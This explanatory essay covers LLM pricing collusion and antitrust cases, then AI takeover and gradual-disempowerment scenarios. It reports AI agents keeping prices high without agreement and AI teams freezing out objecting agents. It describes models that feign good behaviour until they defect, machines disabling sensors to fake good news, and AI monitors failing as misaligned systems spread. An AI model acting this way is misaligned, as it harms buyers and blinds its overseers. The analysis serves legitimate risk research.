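Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were highest when the instructions repeated that profit came first. When the instructions instead included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, GPT-4's average price was 1.69, still well above the competitive price. Adding that early profit is better than late profit made almost no difference, although in theory impatient sellers should undercut.

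The models wrote down plans for their next turn, and some of these plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and swapped in a plan that warned against price wars. This raised the model's next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and a plan to undercut lowered it by about as much. The models retaliated only mildly against price cuts. Under the profit-first wording, a model lowered its next price by about a tenth of its rival's cut.

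Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that such results depend on the sellers being alike. Two patient copies of an open model, DeepSeek-R1, priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had access to less of its rival's price history. With five patient sellers it was only 3 per cent, but with three it was 36 per cent. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely reduced prices, so variety does not always protect buyers.

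Lee put cheap models from four companies into markets with four sellers and gave them all the same instructions. On the same profit scale as before, markets of Claude models reached 79 per cent, Gemini 72 and DeepSeek 24. GPT models made no extra profit, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away. With one model from each company, the figure was close to zero. Sellers did better in mixed markets that included Gemini, because Gemini started and ended with the highest price, though the other models priced slightly below it and took more of the profit.

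Lee's results also complicate the idea that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. After the first 30 periods, the Claude and Gemini models cut their prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Their prices stayed high partly because they had mostly stopped reacting, which is closer to habit than to a threat. A rival that noticed this could exploit it by undercutting them.

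How a firm sets up its model also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that models could keep prices high when they were given every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each period. Models that were given only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they competed against copies of themselves.

### A law built around agreements

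Competition law generally forbids agreements between rivals, but high prices without an agreement are usually legal. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries. Authorities have looked for evidence that rivals communicated because high prices can have innocent causes and nobody can observe the pricing rule a manager has in mind.

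The main American test involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. The renters alleged that landlords fed confidential data on rents and occupancy into the software, which used it to recommend prices to their competitors. The Justice Department sued in 2024. This case is easier for the law than one involving two separate programs that track each other's public prices, because the landlords all dealt with one company and gave it data that competitors would normally keep secret.

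RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting liability. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the deal bars it from selling software that uses sensitive competitor data less than a year old or tied to active leases, and puts it under a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the deal in May 2026. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters. Several state cases continue. *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* (Koenig, 2026) reports a July ruling that four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents already covered by the private settlements.

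The Justice Department now maintains that it needs no evidence of a backroom deal or direct contact between competitors, because landlords joined the collusion by adopting the shared tool, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. Courts have not settled the point. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels over their pricing software, which deepened a disagreement with another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit.

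States have also passed their own laws. California made it illegal in 2025 to use a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and New York and Connecticut passed algorithmic pricing laws. New Jersey passed two laws in 2026, one of them on algorithmic rent-setting.

Limits on shared confidential data would do little about the German petrol stations if each station's program learned separately from public prices. Keppo and colleagues say their result on unequal data supports the theory behind the RealPage case, but it does so only partly, because they hid past prices from one seller and not the other, while the settlement restricts confidential data for everyone who uses the software.

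### Who raised the price?

Each program in these experiments had the aim of making a profit, which its owner gave it, and none aimed to make buyers worse off. The high price came from how the programs responded to one another. In that respect, the case resembles the run on Northern Rock.

In Lee's markets, however, changing the model changed the price even when the instructions and incentives stayed the same. If the programs were purely a market force, the price would be much the same whichever one a firm used. The models differed in their tendencies rather than their aims, so this is not enough to make them historical actors, but an economist would have to know which models were in the market to explain the price.

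The firms had more choice, since they decided whether to use the software, which data to give it and what it should do. In the German towns with two or three stations, a single station without the software was apparently enough to keep margins from rising. Its owner had little reason not to adopt the software, since doing so was more profitable, but nothing forced the owner to. New Jersey's case against RealPage depends partly on this choice. Koenig (2026) reported in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that a judge let most of the case proceed in May 2026 because the state alleges that all but one of the landlords largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage.

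Courts can hold such owners responsible without treating a program as a legal person. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Holding owners responsible would be harder if companies were automated and nobody ran them, but landlords and petrol brands still have people in charge.

Individual buyers have much less power. A driver who pays a few cents more per litre cannot tell whether the cause is the oil price or two programs that have stopped undercutting each other, and would gain too little from a lawsuit to bring one alone. Renters recovered money by suing together, after someone had worked out what the software did. Regulators could investigate the software earlier. Calvano and colleagues suggest that they demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulated copy of its market,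 where they could force a price cut and observe the response, which they could never have done with a human manager. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the test would need the firm's whole setup, including the data the program receives and how often it updates, because whether a model prices competitively can depend on the setup.

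## The production web: an economy of automated companies that nobody steers

The pricing programs took over one decision in firms that people still ran. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software taking over nearly every decision in most firms at once. The story ends in human extinction, although no person or machine sets out to cause it.

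The scenario begins with management software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff. Firms that decline to use it fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes extends to the chief executive's job. The most automated firms make deals faster and start trading with one another. Together they supply materials, buildings, power and robot factories, and eventually they need nothing from outside to keep running. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

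At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices also make the companies hard to stop, since lawyers must prove harm to consumers. Regulators lose track of their dealings once the companies switch to digital currencies that leave no paper trail, and even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people can no longer intervene, because they depend on the companies for basic needs and the factories are well defended. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

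### The same ending with a different cast

Critch then rewrites the story so that software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another version, banks keep up by automating themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this an agent-agnostic process, which leads to much the same outcome whichever agents fill the roles in it. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can be at the front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

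The test is to replace one company or AI with another and ask whether the outcome changes. In Critch's stories it does not, because a firm that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to firms that don't. Critch describes competition as a control loop that keeps bringing the economy back towards automation. Another example Critch gives is AI companies that cut safety to keep up with rivals. Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent. The stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since one person wrote all the endings.

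In 2019, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, such as a faked video, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both categories direct attention to one person or machine that could have behaved better. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already added a third category, structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape what people do with a technology. They added it because in many situations the risk would be about as high if any one agent behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

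One of their examples is a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same. But somebody could have left the emergency brake enabled, which would probably have prevented this crash, so structural pressure explains a pattern of such crashes better than it explains any single one.

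*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay from 2022, calls the two ideas essentially the same. Both consider replacing only one agent at a time, so neither shows what would happen if all the agents changed together. For example, a group walking to a restaurant can decide to eat somewhere else, even if no single member could redirect it.

### A firm that keeps its reviewers

Suppose two firms use the same AI and start with equal sales. At one, people review every important decision. The review takes time and money, so that firm grows 12 per cent a year while its rival grows 20 per cent.

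| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales with human review | 100 | 176 | 311 | 965 |
| Sales without review | 100 | 249 | 619 | 3,834 |
| Market share of the firm with review | 50% | 41% | 33% | 20% |

If the two firms swapped policies, the result would be the same with the names reversed, as Critch's test requires. A law that made both firms keep their reviewers would hold each firm's share at 50 per cent.

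The result also depends on who is harmed by mistakes. If errors that a reviewer would have caught cost the second firm 7 per cent of its sales each year, it would grow by only 11.6 per cent, and the careful firm would slowly outgrow it. Competition therefore puts careful firms at a disadvantage mainly when the harm falls on other people or arrives much later, as with the loss of water and farmland in Critch's story.

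Customers could also change the result by paying extra for human involvement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no sign that they would. In studies with 1,025 participants, telling buyers that a person had designed a computer game did not raise what they were willing to pay, and games that an AI designed alone did better than those of amateurs and professional creatives working with an AI. People may care more about who checks their bank or medicine than about who designed a game, but a firm would be unwise to rely on that.

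Reviews may get worse even at a firm that keeps its reviewers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills overseers need. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that automating junior jobs removes the training that produces expert reviewers, and that using one AI to check another creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. It warns of a "Hollow Economy" with high measured activity and little human control. Its remedies include strict pricing of liability, which in the example would make the second firm pay for its errors.

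### Christiano's two stories

Two years before Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot find out in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI widens the gap between these two kinds of goal by making the measurable kind much easier to achieve. In this scenario, a police force learns to reduce complaints by suppressing them, and a company learns to raise profits by manipulating its customers.

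People correct these measures for a while, then automate the correcting too when it becomes too complicated for them. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer. This story describes a force, because it doesn't require any of the systems to seek power over people, only to pursue narrow targets, and replacing one system with another would barely change the drift.

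Christiano's second story has actors in it. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because performing well is how it would gain influence. If people then gave more power to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best strategy. Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, they would stop cooperating. They would not need a shared plan to do this. These systems have two of the marks of a historical actor: their aims outlast any one task, and they change their methods when people try to stop them.

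In the first story, society comes to depend on machines it does not understand, and in the second, that dependence is exploited. Readers can easily miss this connection. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording led people to overlook the robot armies, and pointed to a Vox article that described the first story as one of human irrelevance. If automated systems control the weapons, a slow drift can still end in a seizure of power.

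### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Christiano thinks both stories result from a failure to make AI try to do what people intend. In the discussion after Critch's post, he said the same of the production web. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as the others, but would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, including breathable air. An aligned AI chief executive would warn the board long before oxygen ran short.

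Critch answered that the board would already have given up such meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, but the board finds that this slows the company down and tells the AI to act alone. The AI might warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to stop, but none manages to get them to do so.

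Christiano sees a standard case of misalignment in an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further and further from what they want. He and Critch disagree partly about what "alignment" means. If alignment is a matter of degree, Critch is right that a company can trade it away a little at a time, and Christiano is right that the companies at the end of the story have hardly any left.

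The two also disagreed about how much competitors lose by showing restraint. Christiano estimated that an owner who saves 95 per cent of income, in an economy where the average is 99 per cent, would see their share of the economy fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is nearer a third. Either way, the owner ends up thousands of times richer. The firm with reviewers also lost more than half of its market share while its sales grew almost tenfold. Losing share to a rival is fatal only if the rival can then take, or buy up, what people need to live.

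Critch replied that small advantages add up without alarming anyone. A group that cares only about growth gives its country an edge, other countries copy it, and the copies eventually crowd out everyone with other values. Christiano could not see why such a group would beat people who invest just as much but care about something else.

Shulman added that governments would step in. The United States and China can regulate or coerce their companies, and aligned AI advisers would warn leaders of their own imminent deaths. Shulman thought the problem was more like avoiding nuclear war than cutting carbon emissions. Critch still put the chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most.

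Warnings are of little use if people can't judge whether they are true. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which Christiano posted soon after Critch's story, people protect themselves from a similar automated economy with more and more sensors and automated auditors. They also train AI watchdogs to report dangers, but the watchdogs can always find something frightening to report, and people become numb to the warnings. If one country stopped automating while others continued, it would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the machines disable the sensors and replace the data with good news. These machines are misaligned, so the story does not refute Christiano's claim about aligned ones, but it implies that people would need a way to tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one.

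A warning about the harm from layoffs may not prevent them, even if every firm believes it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that foresee exactly what their layoffs will do. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, saving the firm 70. The lost wages reduce spending on the industry's products by 35, but with ten firms, the one that made the layoff bears only 3.5 of that. Each further task is harder to automate, so the firm continues until the extra cost of fitting AI to one more task reaches 66.5, which is the saving minus the firm's own share of the loss. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at 35. A promise to stop there would not hold, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. A tax of 31.5 per automated task, equal to the loss that falls on the other nine firms, would make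 all of them stop at 35.

This model fits only the early part of Critch's story, because its firms still need human customers and the production web eventually does not. For that part, the model supports both Critch's doubts about voluntary restraint and Shulman's view that a government could act where firms cannot.

Aligned AI can prevent the outcome only if the systems volunteer bad news, their users believe it, and somebody can restrain everyone at once. Critch's ending requires restraint to stay expensive and governments to keep failing to agree even when their own leaders' lives are at stake. That is hard to believe if the AIs are honest and competent, so Christiano and Shulman have the better argument on extinction. A milder ending, in which people survive but decide very little, is much easier to believe. People would lose influence slowly, in a way that resembles carbon emissions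 more than nuclear war, so no leader would face a deadline and each concession to speed would look reasonable at the time.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) come close to running Critch's test in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of one model play electricity users who share a reserve that refills itself. The researchers told each copy to keep its own supply going and gave it no way to communicate with the others. When demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate, the groups sustained it. When demand exceeded that rate by 10 or 20 per cent, groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok models all drained the reserve and damaged their own later supply.

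Replacing one developer's model with another's did not change the basic result, but a different kind of agent would have. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The models behaved like impatient users, so the failure came partly from the models themselves, as Christiano would expect. Three products can fail in the same way because they share a weakness, not only because their situation leaves them no alternative.

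Teams of agents can also behave worse than their members do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single models and to teams built from the same model. One task was to increase a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely. Agents given a narrow part of the work lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

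These teams cooperated, so competition cannot explain the result. It shows that an organisation can work around an objector even without pressure from a rival. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to the system they form, but concedes that none of the studies it discusses established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Christiano's claim about well-aligned systems therefore remains untested.

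Competition can also work in people's favour. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user who consults several AIs with different faults can do nearly as well as someone using a perfectly aligned one, if some mixture of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own. For example, a user might get good advice by combining one AI that is too cautious with another that is too bold. The condition fails if every AI ignores the same thing, so competition among companies that all disregard drinking water will not protect it.

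### Whether alignment would last

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether competition would leave AI systems aligned even if developers had aligned them well. In Mohseni's model, people can get good terms from AIs that do not care about them only while the AIs need something people supply, or while people can set back the AIs' goals enough. People lose the first kind of leverage over a production web that makes everything it needs. As the economy grows, supporting people takes a smaller share of its output, as Christiano's saving example suggests, but growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to support them.

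Caring for people takes resources that an AI could otherwise use to multiply. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch 30 per cent of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half of what each one has, misaligned AIs lose 15 per cent of their resources on average, and the aligned ones multiply faster. If monitors catch only 15 per cent, the average loss falls to 7.5 per cent, and the misaligned AIs multiply faster. In this model, aligning each system is necessary, but the alignment lasts only as long as somebody enforces it.

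Enforcement can also fail if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because monitoring weakens as misaligned AIs spread. With these numbers, aligned AIs recover if less than a third of the population is misaligned, and lose everything if the share is higher. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, and building ways to bind AIs to future terms before people lose the ability to halt the transition.

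## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a case about institutions that resembles Mohseni's about AIs. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, they argue, because none of them has ever been able to run without people. If AI takes over the work, people could lose their influence even if every AI does what its owner asked. The argument has six steps:

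1. Large systems such as markets and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
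4. Some systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence one another, so a loss in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If they all drift, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

People exert explicit control on purpose, for example by striking or boycotting a company, and implicit control without intending to. Even a government that never holds elections has a reason to build schools and clinics if it needs skilled workers to tax and healthy recruits for its army. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

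*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the framework assumes today's institutions are responsive enough to correct their own mistakes. If they are not, everything built on that assumption needs to be reconsidered. The objection weakens the proposed remedies more than the warning. An institution that already ignores people can still get worse when it stops needing them, but strengthening elections will not help much where elections already change little.

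### Wages and spending

People do most of the work in the United States economy and buy most of what it produces. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn a living, and customers can afford it because they are paid for their own work. If AI does all these jobs more cheaply, including the customers' jobs, coffee will still be easy to make, but most people will have lost the income that made it worth selling to them.

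Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody had to decide what to calculate, so displaced workers could move to more complex jobs. AI may do those jobs too. Employers can copy an AI system and run it day and night without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. The expectation of automation also speeds it up, because students and firms have less reason to invest in skills that a machine may soon have.

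A simple model shows how this could affect people's economic influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, all of which workers spend. The other 40 goes to owners of capital, who spend a quarter of it. Consumer spending is then 70% of output, as in the United States. Now suppose output grows tenfold while the wage share falls to zero.

| | Today | Partly automated | Fully automated |
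|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Wage share | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Wages | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Consumer spending | 70 | 142.5 | 250 |
| Consumers' share of output | 70% | 47.5% | 25% |

Consumers end up spending more than three times as much as today, but their share of output falls from 70 to 25 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People are richer, but most of the economy's output goes to other uses, such as building more computers. Halfway through, total wages are 50 per cent higher than at the start, so a worker looking only at pay would see no reason for alarm.

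In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. For example, a household's income might rise from 100 to 200 while the cost of its food, energy and housing rises from 50 to 250, because data centre operators outbid households for land and power. The household could no longer afford these basics, even if entertainment were almost free.

Much of the dispute over the thesis is about who controls the 750 that consumers leave unspent, which the table does not show. If people own all the capital, they still receive the whole 1,000 and could spend more of it.

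### Ideas that no longer need human believers

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which beliefs, recipes and customs compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Both kinds have needed living people to carry them. A belief that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually run out of believers, which has limited how harmful a culture could become.

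AI can weaken that limit because it can write, recommend and pass on ideas itself. In an early and mostly harmless case in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney entered the text that developers used to train later models. Sydney spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. After that training, a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

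AI might also produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people can learn to resist them, since people took years to learn to recognise spam and internet propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AIs make culture mainly for one another, or use people as a resource in ideological battles that people barely understand.

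In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, accepts that culture would lose an important limit. But he expects people to keep control of demand. If they have the money, he argues, they can reward culture that is good for them, and others will copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it can change the demand.

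A commenter on Davidson's post suggested that the volume of content might not determine what people choose, because their attention is limited and a small share of a vast AI economy might be enough to fill it. If groups friendly to human interests paid for 1 per cent of the content, it might be about as engaging as the other 99 per cent, and people could choose it because they liked its message. This works only if people can find that 1 per cent, which depends on who runs the systems that recommend content to them.

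### States that do not need their citizens

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to be more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and within two generations both countries were democracies.

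AI could remove a state's need for its citizens in several places at once. If AI produces most of the wealth, the government can tax AI profits and has less reason to care whether citizens prosper. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but automated forces would refuse only if someone had designed them to. Surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew, removing revolution as a last resort. And if AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need another AI to understand them.

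In the relative version of this outcome, crime falls, public services improve, and elections continue, but politicians depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what those laws mean. In the absolute version, the state looks after its own survival and treats people as a nuisance to manage.

The main evidence that states behave this way comes from oil-rich countries. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that rely more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on taxing their citizens. Kulveit told CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that such states tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most citizens' taxes or votes. A state with an AI economy and an AI army might become authoritarian for the same reason.

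Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil and it stayed one, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. Today's democracies would enter an AI economy with courts, parties and a free press already in place. But Norway is only a partial test, since Norwegians still do most of the country's work and serve in its army. Even autocratic oil states need human police. AI could remove kinds of dependence on people that oil did not, so the comparison with oil states may understate the danger for a fully automated state and overstate it for a country in the early stages of automation.

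Even a country with a good welfare state, like Norway, could leave many people relatively disempowered. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes another blog, No Set Gauge, which describes the best case as a richer, more unequal and unprecedentedly static Norway. In that scenario, everyone lives well, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the world beyond their own circle.

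### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the connections between markets, governments and public opinion can do harm, although people often hope that governments will restrain markets and public opinion will restrain governments. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar reason to influence the politicians who might stop them, and more money to do it with.

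Trying to repair one system can also weaken another. Suppose wages disappear and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI. People still have money, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government polices AI-made media to protect culture, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct power would leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI had already distorted.

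Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, complains that critics answer concerns about one part of society by appealing to another. When he raises the economy, they say the state will redistribute. When he raises the state, they say democratic culture will hold it in check, and when he raises culture, they suggest an economic or political fix. Each answer is sensible alone, but they all rely on institutions that are losing their need for people at the same time.

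Davidson asks why the three systems would not keep one another healthy, since they start out in fairly good shape. The question is fair, because feedback can reinforce a good state as well as a bad one. The argument predicts decline because a single cause, people becoming unnecessary, would weaken all three systems. If three safeguards each have a 20 per cent chance of failing for unrelated reasons, all three fail less than 1 per cent of the time. If a single cause can bring down all of them, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. The thesis therefore depends on the claim that people will become unnecessary nearly everywhere, and it weakens if important kinds of work continue to need them.

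### Kasirzadeh's slow route to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow path to disaster, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this an accumulative existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover, and it is decisive, rather than accumulative, if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard example of a decisive risk, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips stops people from switching it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips.

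In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust the officials trying to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without those earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

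In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose influence without either the attack or the collapse. Institutions may work better than ever by the usual measures, with rising output and falling crime, while people decide less and less. The warning signs therefore differ from those of accumulative risk, where an observer would look for things that are breaking, such as power grids or public trust. Backup systems would help with those failures, but they would not help people who have lost influence over an economy that runs smoothly.

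Kasirzadeh's account also has a weakness, since humanity has recovered from the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but economies recovered from it, so it does not show that a worldwide collapse would be permanent.

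### Could people keep influence by owning capital?

People who lose their wages can still own shares, land and machines. Davidson argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. Even if AIs do earn wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and distribute the revenue to people. On this view, people would still control the 750 in the table.

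Not many people would, though. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that in every standard economic model, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Income would then depend on what people own, and in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect ownership to become ever more unequal because the rich save more of their income and tend to earn higher returns. America's largest university endowments, for instance, earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010 because big funds can hire better managers and have access to more investments. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to be extremely wealthy. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) reports that they see a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

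Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even today's owners of capital would keep their power. The English landed aristocracy was powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but it lost power to entrepreneurs. When an economy changes that fast, much of the new wealth comes from new firms, and owners of old assets can miss out on it. In a comment below Davidson's post, one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. By the time such a company sells shares to the public, earlier investors have already benefited from years of its growth.

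These are good reasons to expect some owners to lose to others, but the entrepreneurs who overtook the aristocrats were people too. For humanity as a whole to lose out, AIs would have to take the entrepreneurs' place and keep the proceeds. Suppose AIs begin with 1 per cent of all wealth. If their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and people's wealth grows by 5 per cent, AIs will own half of everything after about 99 years. If both grow at the same rate, the AIs' share stays at 1 per cent. Participants in the discussion asked why AIs would invest better than people with equally good AI advisers, and no one gave a convincing reason in reply.

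The stability of property rights is a more serious worry. Owners depend on a state to enforce their claims, and Kulveit stresses in reply that people would depend on the state even more once most income came from capital or taxes. A worker who loses a pension fund can keep working, but a person who lives only on shares has no other income. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities that still obeys property law as people understood it in 2025.

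Owning something also does not guarantee control over it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but today's king has almost no say over it. A commenter replied that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and others overthrew James II, which looks more like a takeover. This history shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that powerful owners will lose control without a fight.

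Owning capital would probably keep a minority of people influential for a long time, but it would do little for everyone else. Davidson concludes that gradual disempowerment is more likely to concentrate power among a few people than to take it from everyone. Davidson guesses that if developers solve alignment, all people losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

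### Would anyone notice and resist?

Those few would have strong reasons to stop the process before it reached them. Like Shulman on the production web, Davidson expects honest AI advisers to warn the heads of the leading governments and AI companies in time. These leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep.

Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power, after which an AI would inherit their domain. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the rest. They added that even when cooperation benefits everyone, there may be no obvious way to share the gains. They also said that leaders today choose bad advisers when good ones are available.

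In reply, Kulveit questions whether people at the top control their institutions at all. The nominal head of a large company or state often serves it more than they control it, and AI working for the institution would put the institution's interests above the head's. This fits List and Pettit's view that companies are group agents. Davidson asked why the leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions, and got no direct answer. But if government AI obeyed the president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would have good reason to fight.

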